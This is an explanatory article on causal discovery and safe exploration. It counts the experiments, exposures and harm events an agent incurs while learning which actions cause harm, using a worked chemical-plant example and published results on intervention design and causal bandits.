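# How many harmful actions an agent must take to learn which actions cause harm

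## What counts as a harmful action, and what must the agent learn?

An agent in an unfamiliar system may not know which of its actions cause harm. Sometimes it can find out by watching, asking someone who knows, or practising in a simulation. Otherwise it has to try actions, and some of them will do damage. Two bodies of theory are relevant to how much damage it must do. Researchers in causal discovery count the experiments needed to work out what causes what. Researchers in bandit theory and reinforcement learning study learners that pick actions and see the results, and they count the bad choices.

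Suppose an agent controls eight process variables in a chemical plant: temperature, pressure, coolant flow, feed rate, stirring speed, catalyst dose, acidity and the position of a vent valve. The plant occasionally leaks toxic gas, and the agent does not know which of the eight variables can cause a leak. A ninth variable, the *harm variable*, records whether a leak occurred in each run.

### Why watching is not enough

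A *causal graph* is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. A variable's direct causes are its *parents*, and its direct and indirect causes together are its *ancestors*. If coolant flow affects leaks only through pressure, then pressure is a parent of leaks, while coolant flow is an ancestor but not a parent. Only ancestors matter for harm, because setting any other variable does not change the chance of a leak.

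Some variables always go unmeasured, though. An impurity in the raw material might corrode a seal and also lead operators to turn up the coolant. High coolant flow and leaks would then appear together in the plant's records even if neither affected the other. The unmeasured impurity is a *hidden common cause* of both.

Causal theory therefore distinguishes two kinds of probability. P(leak | X = x) is how often the plant leaks on runs where X happened to take the value x. P(leak | do(X = x)) is how often the plant leaks when someone sets X to x from outside, overriding whatever normally determines X. Setting a variable this way is called an *intervention*.

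The two numbers can differ greatly. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic that gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of its patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Age is a number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4, and a patient on treatment 1 recovers if U is below 0.4 − η, where η is a positive number under 0.4. If η is 0.2, the clinic's records show that nobody on treatment 0 recovers, since all of those patients are above 0.8, while 25% of the patients on treatment 1 do. But if each treatment were given to patients of all ages, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 20% on treatment 1. The records make treatment 1 look better when treatment 0 is better, and collecting more records of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

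Hidden common causes are half the trouble. Even with every relevant variable on record, several graphs can fit the same data. With two variables this is easy to see: X → Y and Y → X both allow X and Y to move together, and passive data show nothing more than that. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the standard illustration with three variables, which in the plant might be these:

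- coolant flow → pressure → leak
- coolant flow ← pressure → leak
- coolant flow ← pressure ← leak

All three graphs imply that coolant flow and leaks are unrelated among runs with the same pressure, and none implies any other independence. A *Markov equivalence class* is a set of graphs that an agent cannot distinguish using passive data alone. The agent might rule out the bottom graph because it knows that leaks come last. Of the remaining two, one has coolant flow driving pressure, so changing the flow changes the chance of a leak, while the other has pressure driving coolant flow, so the agent can set the flow freely without affecting leaks. More passive data will not decide between them without extra assumptions, such as assumptions about the mathematical form of the mechanisms, as *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out.

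Varying the coolant flow at random and checking whether pressure follows would settle the question. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) explains that randomizing a variable cuts it off from its own causes, so the investigator learns what the variable influences but not what influences it. The paper's count of experiments leaves out the harm they can do, such as leaks during the trial if coolant flow does cause them.

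### Experiments, exposures and harm events

In the plant, an *action* is an intervention on one or more of the eight variables. Park and Lee count nine options for a system with two on/off variables, because the agent can leave each one alone, set it low or set it high. Eight on/off variables give 3⁸, or 6,561, options, including leaving them all alone.

A *harmful action* is one whose probability of causing harm is above some accepted limit. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) give each action *a* its own probability μₐ of causing damage and call the action unsafe if μₐ is greater than a limit μ chosen by the designer. In the plant, let the limit be one leak in 1,000 runs.

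Three different counts now become possible, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

An *experiment* is one choice of variables to intervene on, repeated until the resulting frequencies are known. An *exposure* is one use of a harmful action, whether or not harm follows that time. A *harm event* is one occurrence of harm.

Suppose that opening the vent valve leads to a leak once in 100 uses on average, and that the plant never leaks with the valve shut. The probability that the first leak comes on the nth use is 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. The mean of this distribution is 1/0.01, so the agent should expect about 100 exposures per harm event. The actual number varies widely, with a 37% chance of no leak in the first 100 uses and a 5% chance of none in the first 300. An agent can therefore go through hundreds of exposures without causing a leak, which makes it hard to decide, by a sequential test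 or otherwise, when to give up on an action.

A theorem about the number of experiments does not determine the number of exposures or leaks. Suppose the agent measures the valve's effect by opening or shutting it at random over 20,000 runs, which is enough to estimate the leak rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. This one experiment contains about 10,000 exposures and about 100 leaks. An experiment of the same size on stirring speed, which does not affect leaks, contains no exposures and no leaks if the valve stays shut.

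Bandit theory usually keeps score in yet another way, by *regret*: how much worse the agent does over time than the best available policy. In Park and Lee's notation the regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σₐ Δₐ N_T(a),

where N_T(a) is the number of times the agent has chosen action *a*, and Δₐ is the gap between the average reward of the best action and the average reward of *a*. Counting exposures means dropping the gaps and adding up N_T(a) over the harmful actions alone. The two scores can come apart completely. An agent that dawdles on a safe but unproductive setting builds up regret and no exposures, and an agent whose reward takes no account of leaks can do the reverse. The formula also assumes that the agent faces the same choice afresh every round. That fails where there are *traps*, states from which it can never recover its earlier prospects.

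### Three things the agent might be after

How much the agent has to try depends on what it wants to find out. The most ambitious goal is to learn the whole causal graph. Eberhardt and colleagues address this problem, which requires uniquely identifying any acyclic graph on N variables. There are 25 such graphs on three variables and about 1.2 quadrillion on nine, which is the plant's eight variables plus the leak. Much of what distinguishes these graphs doesn't help an agent avoid leaks. For example, the agent doesn't need to know whether stirring speed affects acidity in a plant where neither affects the gas seals.

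Learning which actions cause harm is a smaller task. There are only 256 possible answers to the question of which of the eight variables are ancestors of the leak, one for each subset. Once the agent knows the ancestors, it can rule out harm from any action that changes none of them. This doesn't fully determine which of the other actions are harmful, because an ancestor can be harmless at most of its values, or dangerous only in combination with another variable.

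Acting safely may require neither. An agent can do it by finding one plant setting that stays under the limit and keeping the plant there. Castellano and colleagues argue that finding safe actions is a different and easier problem than finding the best one, because an action is either safe or unsafe. Their agent still tries to detect every unsafe action, which is more than safety requires. A lower bound on the number of experiments needed to learn the whole graph does not by itself imply a bound for an agent that only has to avoid leaks.

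### Harm as a bad outcome, and harm as a worse one

Under the definition so far, harm is a bad outcome. Any leak counts as harm, a sensor can record it, and whether an action is harmful depends only on P(leak | do(a)). But if a worn seal was about to fail anyway, and the plant would have leaked on that run whatever the agent did, did the agent's action do harm?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, base their definition on a view common in philosophy, that an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a chosen *default action*, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. The harm on a given occasion is the amount by which the default would have turned out better, or zero if it would not have. The expected harm of action *a* against default *d* is the average of max{0, U(d) − U(a)},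 where both utilities refer to the same occasion.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both improve the recovery rate by 30 percentage points over no treatment, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it. These are half of the 20% it kills, or 10% of all patients, if its deaths are independent of who would have survived untreated. They prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximizes the recovery rate is indifferent between the treatments, though most doctors would prefer treatment 1.

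No experiment can measure the 10%, because we cannot run one "where the same person is both given and not given treatment" (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012, *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*). A randomized trial shows how many people recover with the drug and how many recover without it, but not how the two groups overlap. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, stress that this holds even for a perfect trial. The trial does give a range. The patients who would live untreated and die treated cannot outnumber those who live untreated (50%) or those who die treated (20%), so they make up between 0% and 20% of the total. This range is the same for both treatments because both trials would produce the same figures, and enrolling more patients would not narrow it.

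Outside knowledge can help determine whether an action causes harm. For example, one might know enough pharmacology to say that a drug never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classes this "no harm" condition as an assumption rather than a trial that could be run. Assuming it is awkward when the goal is to measure harm. A simulator is another option, because its owner can replay an occasion with the same random inputs and a different action, which is impossible in a real plant. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) did this in *Do No Harm* with a simulated rover and a simulated tractor-trailer, penalizing the learner only for violations worse than those a safe default policy would have committed in the same circumstances.

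Researchers also disagree about whether this is the right definition. Whether an action counts as harmful depends heavily on the default it is compared with. A doctor who withholds treatment harms the patient if the default is standard care, but a passing stranger who does the same does not if the default is doing nothing. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a default level of utility and counts an event as harmful if it causes the outcome to fall below that level. In one of its cases, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so by a simple comparison with doing nothing, the bombing causes no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues can handle cases like this by holding the other party's behavior fixed,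 but someone has to decide when to do that.

Sawant and Stensrud object on different grounds. They describe three options for tuberculosis, with six possible outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (full cure):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

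In Sawant and Stensrud's example, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. But at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. Anyone who switches whenever benefit is at least as likely as harm will therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which are 3.5 for all three options. Their example counts against the switching rule, but it has less force against Richens and colleagues' measure, which weighs the size of each loss and can keep one default fixed for every comparison. With a fixed default, each option gets a single number, so no cycle can form.

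For the plant, the gap between the two definitions depends on how safe the default is. Suppose the default setting leaks on 1% of runs and another action leaks on 3%. The share of runs on which that action causes a leak the default would have avoided is then between 2% and 3%, and no number of trials can show where in that range it falls. If the default never leaks, the share is exactly 3%, because the default would have avoided every leak that occurs under the action.

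## How many experiments does it take to find the causes of harm?

The agent in the chemical plant has eight variables to investigate and could experiment on each in turn, but it often needs fewer experiments. The number depends on whether it wants the whole causal graph or only the causes of leaks, and on what it can safely assume about the plant.

### Learning the whole graph

Suppose the agent wants to know every arrow between the eight variables and starts with no data. Eberhardt and colleagues proved that, in a system of N variables without hidden common causes, an agent that can randomize only one variable per experiment needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case, even if it chooses each experiment based on earlier results. They also proved that an agent that can randomize any number of variables at once, independently of each other, needs only ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding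 down. The first agent would therefore need 7 experiments for eight variables and 999 for 1,000 variables, while the second would need 4 and 10.

The proof looks at what an experiment reveals about each pair of variables:

- In a *directional test*, the agent randomizes exactly one variable of the pair. An arrow from that variable to the other will show up. If nothing shows up, there may be no arrow, or there may be an arrow the other way, which the randomization has cut.
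- In an *adjacency test*, the agent randomizes neither variable. It learns whether there is an arrow but not, in general, which way the arrow points.
- In a *zero-information test*, the agent randomizes both and learns nothing about the pair.

A directional test plus an adjacency test settles a pair, and so do two directional tests in opposite directions. An experiment that randomizes K of the N variables runs a directional test on K(N − K) pairs, which is largest when K is half of N. The plant has eight variables and therefore 28 pairs, so randomizing one variable runs a directional test on 7 pairs, and randomizing four runs one on 16.

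The best plan is therefore to keep halving. Give each variable a three-digit binary label: temperature 000, pressure 001, coolant flow 010, feed rate 011, stirring speed 100, catalyst dose 101, acidity 110, vent valve 111. Each experiment randomizes the variables whose labels have a 1 in a particular position.

| Experiment | Variables randomized | Pairs getting their first directional test |
|---|---|---|
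| 1 | stirring speed, catalyst dose, acidity, vent valve | 16 |
| 2 | coolant flow, feed rate, acidity, vent valve | 8 |
| 3 | pressure, feed rate, catalyst dose, vent valve | 4 |
| 4 | none | 0 |

Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so three experiments give all 28 pairs a directional test. But the agent randomizes the vent valve in all three, so it can't yet tell whether pressure influences the valve or has no connection with it. The fourth experiment, in which the agent only watches, gives every pair an adjacency test and lets the agent distinguish these two cases. With only seven variables, the agent could leave out the label 111, and three experiments would be enough.

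An agent limited to one variable at a time does so much worse because it may pick variables in an unlucky order. Suppose an arrow joins every pair of variables, and the agent happens to start with the last variable in the causal order and work backward. Each variable it randomizes influences none of the remaining ones, so none of them responds. Eberhardt and colleagues also give a formula for in-between cases. An agent that can randomize at most k variables at once, with k below N/2, needs (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k experiments in the worst case. If the agent could randomize two variables at a time, the plant's count would fall from 7 to 5.

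The leak adds no experiments to these totals. The agent knows that arrows can only point into the leak, so it needs only one adjacency test per variable, and the experiments already include those tests.

### What past records save

The records of a plant that has run for years are in effect the results of the passive experiment. If there are no hidden common causes, they reveal the Markov equivalence class, which can save the agent more than one experiment. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2008) discusses the kind of three-variable class in the previous section, where pressure sits between coolant flow and leaks and the directions of the arrows are unknown. Randomizing pressure reveals the direction of both arrows in one experiment, because a neighbor responds only if pressure causes it. In the paper's five-variable example, the class contains 12 of the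 29,281 possible graphs, and two well-chosen experiments always identify the right one.

Eberhardt noticed that the difficulty comes from *cliques*, groups of variables in which an arrow joins every pair. Learning the direction of one arrow often reveals the direction of others, but much less so inside a clique. He conjectured that if an agent knows the class and can randomize many variables at once, the number of experiments it needs is log₂ of the size of the largest clique, rounded up. Hauser and Bühlmann proved this in 2014. The agent needs three experiments for eight variables with arrows between all of them, but only one for eight variables in a chain, where the largest clique has two members, because it can randomize every second variable.

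Suppose the agent can set only one variable at a time. *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022) starts with an easier task, which is to confirm a correct guess about which graph in the equivalence class is the true one. The graph's *verification number* is the smallest number of single-variable experiments that would confirm the guess. An agent without such a guess needs at least that many experiments, because it too must rule out every other graph in the class.

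Choo and colleagues found an exact way to calculate the verification number. They call an arrow X → Y a *covered edge* if X and Y have the same parents, not counting X itself. Reversing a covered edge gives another graph in the same class, so passive data can never reveal its direction. A set of experiments confirms the graph if and only if, for every covered edge, at least one experiment sets one end and not the other. The verification number is therefore the size of the smallest set of variables that includes at least one end of every covered edge. Covered edges never form loops, even when their directions are ignored, so a computer can find this set quickly.

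In the chain X₁ → X₂ → … → X₈, only X₁ → X₂ is a covered edge. (X₂ → X₃ isn't, because X₂ has X₁ as a parent and X₃ doesn't.) So one experiment confirms the whole chain. The agent sets X₁ and sees X₂ respond. If the next arrow pointed from X₃ to X₂, then X₁ and X₃ would be separate causes of X₂, and in the passive data they would be unrelated overall but related among runs with the same X₂. The data don't have this pattern, so the arrow must point from X₂ to X₃. The same argument gives the direction of each later arrow.

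An agent without an expert doesn't know where the chain starts. It can set a variable near the middle, see which neighbors respond, and continue in the half that contains the start. The counts for eight variables, with the class known and one variable set at a time, come out as follows:

| Task | Chain | Arrows between all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a correct guess | 1 | 4 |
| Search, choosing each experiment after seeing the last | at most 3 | at most 7 |
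| Search, choosing all experiments in advance | 4 | 7 |

The differences grow quickly with size. On a chain of 1,000 variables, the three tasks take 1, at most 9, and 500 experiments.

Choo and colleagues' search algorithm extends the halving idea to any equivalence class. In the part of the graph where directions are still unknown, the agent finds a clique whose removal would leave pieces with at most half of the variables each. It experiments on each member of the clique, then repeats the procedure in the pieces. About log₂ n rounds are enough for n variables. Any method needs at least ⌊ω/2⌋ experiments when the graph contains a clique of size ω, and Choo and colleagues use this to show that each round uses at most twice the verification number of experiments. The whole search therefore takes at most a constant multiple of log n times as many experiments as confirming a correct guess. The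 chain shows that no algorithm can improve on the log n factor in general.

This is a good guarantee, but the agent can't use it to work out a limit on the number of experiments beforehand, because the verification number depends on which graph in the class is the true one. In one eight-variable class that Choo and colleagues work through, the verification number is 3 for some graphs and 4 for others.

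### Looking only for the direct causes of harm

If the agent only wants to know the parents of the leak, it needs only one experiment in principle, in which it randomizes all eight variables at once. This gives every variable a directional test with the leak, and one such test per pair is enough because the leak can't influence anything in the plant. The parents are the variables that still affect leaks when the agent controls for the other seven.

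If there are no hidden common causes and the agent knows the exact frequencies, it may not need that experiment. It can identify the parents from the records, because they are the variables that stay associated with leaks whichever other variables it holds equal. But one hidden common cause is enough to make the records misleading. The single big experiment avoids this problem, though it puts the plant through all 256 combinations of settings, including any that nobody would choose to try.

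A more cautious agent might set one variable at a time and leave the rest under normal control. Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning*, designed an algorithm for this, called randomized parent search. They wrote it for an agent looking for the direct cause of a reward, but it works the same way for a leak. It needs no prior knowledge of the graph or the equivalence class. In its basic form it assumes that the leak has at most one parent, P:

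1. Start with all the variables as candidates.
2. Pick a candidate X at random. Set it to each of its possible values, and note which other variables change and whether the leak rate changes.
3. If the leak rate changes, X is either P or an ancestor of P. Remember X, and keep only the candidates that changed in response to it.
4. If the leak rate doesn't change, discard X and every candidate that changed in response to it. None of them can be P, because then X would have affected the leak rate too.
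5. Repeat until no candidates remain. The last variable remembered in step 3 is P. If there isn't one, the leak has no parent among the variables.

In a small plant, coolant flow drives pressure, pressure causes leaks, and feed rate drives acidity. Suppose the agent picks feed rate first. Acidity changes but the leak rate doesn't, so the agent rules out both feed rate and acidity. Next it picks coolant flow. Pressure and the leak rate both change, so it remembers coolant flow and keeps pressure as the only candidate. Finally it picks pressure, and the leak rate changes again. No candidates remain, so after three experiments the answer is pressure. If the agent had picked pressure first, it would have needed only one experiment.

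Konobeev and colleagues derived an exact formula for the expected number of variables on which the agent has to experiment:

E[N] = Σ_X 1 / |(A(P) △ A(X)) ∪ {X}|

Here A(X) is the set of ancestors of X, including X itself, and A(P) △ A(X) is the set of variables in exactly one of the two ancestor sets. Suppose the agent picks a variable Y before X. If Y is an ancestor of P but not of X, the leak rate changes but X doesn't, so X drops out at step 3. If Y is an ancestor of X but not of P, X drops out at step 4. The agent therefore experiments on X only if it picks X before all the variables that would eliminate it. In a random order, the chance of this is 1 divided by the size of the group made up of X and those variables. Adding these chances over all the variables gives the expected number of experiments.

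Suppose eight variables form a chain, X₁ → … → X₈, where X₈ is the direct cause of leaks. The variables that would eliminate Xᵢ are the ones after it, so its group, which includes Xᵢ itself, has 9 − i members. The reciprocals of the group sizes add up to 1/8 + 1/7 + … + 1/2 + 1, or about 2.7.

If the eight variables are unconnected and one of them, P, causes leaks, experimenting on a harmless variable rules out only that variable, while experimenting on P rules out all the others. An agent that picks variables in random order therefore continues until it has experimented on P. Each of the seven harmless variables has a 1/2 chance of coming before P, so the expected number of experiments, including the one on P, is 7 × 1/2 + 1 = 4.5.

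The same formula gives results for other graphs:

| Graph | 8 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Chain ending at the cause of leaks | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Unconnected, one variable causes leaks | 4.5 | 500.5 |
| Unconnected, no variable causes leaks | 8 | 1,000 |
| The cause of leaks also drives every other variable directly | 8 | 1,000 |

An agent in a harmless but unconnected plant has to test everything before it can be sure that nothing causes leaks. In the bottom row, even when the agent finds the true cause on its first try, all the other variables have changed too. Any of them could be the route by which that cause produces leaks, so the agent has to rule them out one at a time.

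More generally, Konobeev and colleagues prove that the expected number of experiments grows only like log n, or a power of it, if large candidate sets always contain enough useful variables. A variable is useful if it is an ancestor of P, or if it is not an ancestor but influences a good share of the remaining candidates. Under looser conditions, the number is at most of order n / log_d n, where d is the largest number of arrows touching any one variable. This is only slightly better than testing every variable. Graphs that branch like a tree are the worst cases.

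Konobeev and colleagues prove that the same sum is a lower bound for any algorithm that sets one variable at a time and must work however the variables are labeled. Before the agent has experimented on a variable, its label carries no information, so the agent can do no better than pick at random. An agent that already knows the equivalence class doesn't have to pick at random. On trees, an earlier algorithm by Greenewald and colleagues uses that knowledge to find the parent in order log n experiments.

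If the leak has several parents, the agent repeats the search. Suppose coolant flow and pressure both cause leaks directly, and coolant flow also affects pressure. The first search returns pressure, the later of the two. The agent then fixes pressure at a chosen value and searches again among the variables that pressure does not influence. Coolant flow can no longer act through pressure, so if it still changes the leak rate, it must affect leaks by another route. Under conditions similar to those for the first search, the number of variables tested grows in proportion to the number of parents. But the agent must try each value of a candidate with every combination of values of the parents it has already found. With on/off variables and two known parents, each new candidate requires eight settings instead of two.

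### Frequencies are never exact

All of these counts treat an experiment as something that ends with the right answer, but a real agent sees a limited number of runs. Konobeev and colleagues calculate how many would guarantee success. Let Δ be the smallest change in the leak rate that the agent must not miss, K the number of values each variable can take, and δ the acceptable chance of any mistake in the whole search. Where the leak rate is the hardest thing to measure, each setting needs

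(32/Δ²) × ln(8nK(K+1)ⁿ/δ)

runs. For the plant's eight on/off variables, with Δ at one percentage point and δ at 5%, this comes to about 5.3 million runs per setting. The formula is very cautious, since it allows for outcomes that vary much more than rare leaks do. At leak rates near 1%, tens of thousands of runs would be ample. But the 1/Δ² is real, at least when the leak rate stays about the same: detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many runs.

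With too few runs, the agent gets some arrows wrong. *DODO* (Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio, 2025) tested an agent that learns a noisy simulated system on a fixed budget. The agent watches for a while, then sets each variable in turn, checks statistically which others have changed, and removes arrows that look indirect. It beat methods that only watch, except when the budget was very small. Part of its success comes from setting each variable to twice the largest average value it has seen for any variable, which makes the effects stand out from the noise. In a real plant, interventions that large could cause damage, such as a burst pipe.

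### Hidden common causes

Hidden common causes can make two unconnected variables look directly connected. When they are present, adjacency tests are unreliable, and so is Eberhardt and colleagues' fourth experiment.

Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents*, studied how many experiments this takes. The agent needs few if it only wants to know which variables are ancestors of which others. For every pair of variables X and Y, it needs one experiment that randomizes X but not Y, and another that randomizes Y but not X. It can cover every pair by using each digit of the binary labels twice, once randomizing the variables with a 1 and once those with a 0. That makes about 2 log₂ n experiments, or six for the plant. Randomizing a variable cuts any link between it and its hidden causes, so a response is always a real effect.

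Telling direct causes from indirect ones is harder. If there are no hidden common causes, the agent can check whether X directly affects Y by comparing runs in which the variables between them have the same values. With hidden common causes, this comparison can mislead. Suppose X and a hidden variable both affect Z, one of the variables in between, and the hidden variable also affects Y. Among runs with the same Z, X and the hidden variable become related even if they are otherwise independent, so X can look like a direct cause of Y when it isn't. The agent can avoid this error by setting the value of Z instead of only comparing runs in which Z happened to be the same.

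Addanki and colleagues show that for some graphs, any plan fixed in advance needs order n experiments just to find the arrows between the measured variables. They also give a randomized method that recovers the whole graph, including the hidden causes, with order nτ log n + n log n experiments, where τ measures how many variables like Z can get in the way between any two others. To detect a hidden cause behind an arrow X → Y, the method compares P(Y | X = x) with P(Y | do(X = x)) while blocking other routes. If the two differ, something unmeasured influences both X and Y, as age did in the clinic with two treatments. The theorem assumes that each hidden variable influences exactly two measured ones, which is a strong restriction because an impurity could easily affect five.

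The order n result is less discouraging for an agent that only cares about leaks. One way to find all the arrows is to take each variable in turn and randomize all the others. This takes n experiments, but only the one that randomizes all eight process variables tests what causes the leak. Randomized parent search also works fairly well when there are hidden variables, because every step compares what happens with and without an intervention. Konobeev and colleagues assume there are none for a different reason, to ensure that the best possible action is always one that sets the parents.

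*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) also allows for hidden common causes, but studies the typical case instead of the worst case. It assumes a random graph in which randomly chosen variables are set one at a time. It then takes the causal order that best fits the results and measures the share of true arrows that run against that order. In dense graphs, where any two variables have a fixed chance of being connected, the expected share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d as the number of variables d grows. In sparse graphs, where each variable has only a few arrows however large the graph gets, the share need not shrink, but it varies less from one random graph to another as the graphs grow. Simulations with 30 to 2,000 variables showed the same pattern, except in some networks dominated by a few very well-connected variables.

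This is encouraging for someone mapping a network of thousands of genes, who can tolerate a few errors. It is less useful for avoiding harm, because even if very few arrows are wrong, one of them could be the one arrow that leads to the leak.

### Effects that cancel out

Almost all of these results also rely on *faithfulness*, the assumption that if one variable influences another, the influence will be detectable in the data. The assumption fails when a variable acts along two routes whose effects cancel. Suppose that increasing the coolant flow prevents leaks by protecting the seals but also causes leaks by raising the pressure. If the two effects are equally strong, changing the flow does not change the leak rate.

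Such a coincidence would be rare in a system put together at random. But Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, point out that engineers design for cancellation and evolution selects for it. Cells have backup pathways that keep a gene's activity steady when another gene fails, and controllers in a chemical plant keep temperature and pressure steady.

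Cancellation can make a randomized parent search fail. In the example, both coolant flow and pressure cause leaks directly. Half the time, the agent tries coolant flow before pressure. It sees the pressure change and the leak rate stay the same, so it discards both variables and concludes that neither causes leaks. Konobeev and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every ancestor of the leak changes the leak rate by more than some minimum amount. The random-graph results need a similar assumption, which allows for hidden common causes but also fails under cancellation.

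Mazaheri and colleagues use a weaker assumption. When the agent sets X, they require a response only from those children of X (the variables it influences directly) that X reaches by no other route, so no second route can cancel the effect. Every variable that influences anything has at least one such child, the one that comes earliest in the causal order. Any longer route from X to a child must first pass through another child that comes earlier in that order, so the earliest child has no second route. The requirement must also hold while the agent keeps other variables fixed. In linear models, it means that no single arrow can be too weak, whereas ordinary faithfulness also requires that combinations of arrows don't add up to nearly zero.

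The method has two steps. First, the agent sets each variable on its own, records which others change, and infers further ancestor relationships from the results. For example, if coolant flow changes pressure, and pressure changes the leak rate, coolant flow must be an ancestor of the leak rate. This step gives all the ancestor relationships, even the ones that cancellation had hidden. Second, the agent tests every possible arrow X → Y by fixing the other remaining possible parents of Y and changing X. If Y doesn't change, there is no arrow.

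The method needs many experiments, on the order of n² for n variables. With eight variables, it can take 8 experiments in the first step and 28 in the second, or 36 in total, compared with 4 for Eberhardt and colleagues' method. Some experiments set as many as n − 1 variables at once. A version that sets fewer at a time can leave false arrows in the graph if two variables are connected by too many separate routes to block them all.

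Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on 30 random graphs with 10 variables and about 25 arrows each, using 1,000 samples per intervention. With strong interventions and no limit on how many variables it could set, the method made about 4 errors per graph, fewer than either of two standard methods. In graphs with built-in cancellation, the standard methods made about 15 to 19 errors, while the new method recovered most of the structure. With weak interventions, it did no better than the others. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

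An agent that only wants to know which variables can affect leaks could stop after the first step, with 8 experiments. Its list would correctly include coolant flow. Changing the coolant flow alone never changes the leak rate, but it does once something else holds the pressure steady.

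## Do fewer experiments mean fewer harmful actions?

Running fewer experiments often doesn't reduce the number of harmful actions. An experiment can include one intervention or many, and each intervention can be dangerous or harmless. A plan can use fewer experiments by setting more variables in each one, but the extra interventions may cause extra leaks.

### Experiments, interventions and exposures

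The halving design finds the plant's whole causal graph with three experiments and some passive data. Each experiment sets four variables, which makes 12 interventions in total if each variable set in each experiment counts as one. An agent that sets one variable at a time needs seven experiments but makes only seven interventions. For 1,000 variables, the halving design takes 10 experiments and about 4,900 interventions, while setting one variable at a time takes 999 of each.

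Eberhardt and colleagues counted only experiments, but exposures can be roughly estimated too. Suppose that each experiment lasts 1,000 runs, every variable is either at its normal value or high, exactly one variable is harmful when high, and no other variable influences it. An experiment that randomizes the harmful variable then contains about 500 exposures, and the other experiments contain none. Under the halving design, a harmful variable labeled 111 produces about 1,500 exposures and one labeled 000 produces none, with an average of 750 over the eight labels. Setting one variable at a time produces 500, or none if the harmful variable is the one that the agent never sets, so the average is about 440.

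When most of the variables are harmful, the comparison reverses and the halving design causes fewer exposures. If all eight are harmful, about 15 in 16 runs of each halving experiment have at least one of the four randomized variables high. That gives about 2,800 exposures over the three experiments, against 3,500 for the slower plan. The halving design has fewer because a run with several harmful variables high still counts as one exposure. With labels assigned at random, it has the lower total once six of the eight variables are harmful.

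For an agent that only wants the direct cause of leaks, the graph matters even more. Randomized parent search sets one variable at a time and uses each result to eliminate others. Konobeev and colleagues' formula gives the expected number of experiments. They did not count how many of those can change the leak rate, but this follows directly from each graph:

| Graph with 8 variables | Expected experiments | Expected experiments that can change the leak rate |
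|---|---|---|
| Chain ending at the cause of leaks | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Unconnected, one variable causes leaks | 4.5 | 1 |
| Unconnected, no variable causes leaks | 8 | 0 |
| The cause of leaks also drives every other variable directly | 8 | 1 |

In the chain, every variable is an ancestor of the leak, so every intervention can alter the harm. If the variables are unconnected, only an intervention on the cause itself can. The chain is the quickest graph to search and also the most dangerous. With 1,000 variables, the agent needs about 7.5 experiments in the chain, all of them risky, and about 500 in the unconnected plant, one of them risky. The agent can learn about many variables from one experiment in the chain because the effects spread along the arrows, which also carry them to the gas seals.

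### Sparing the most dangerous variables

An agent that already suspects some variables more than others can assign the binary labels so that it sets the most suspect ones least often. Kocaoglu, Dimakis and Vishwanath (2017) point out in *Cost-Optimal Learning of Causal Graphs* that the agent sets a variable once for each 1 in its label. If the vent valve looks most dangerous, the agent should swap the valve's label of 111 for 000 so that it never sets the valve.

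The agent can still learn what the valve does. Setting each of the other variables provides a directional test between that variable and the valve, and the passive data provide the adjacency tests. For leaks, the adjacency test alone is enough.

This doesn't work if there may be hidden common causes, because they make adjacency tests unreliable. Addanki and colleagues' six-experiment plan for that case uses 24 interventions and leaves no variable out, setting each one exactly three times.

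Even without hidden common causes, a variable that the agent never sets can change. If temperature influences the valve, randomizing the temperature will sometimes open the valve.

Longer labels allow a more gradual trade. With four digits instead of three, there is one label without any 1s, four labels with a single 1, and six with two. Giving the eight variables the lightest labels available produces these minimum totals for a plant with arrows between all pairs, assuming that the agent also has passive data:

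| Experiments | Interventions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 |

The halving design and the one-at-a-time plan are the two ends of this table.

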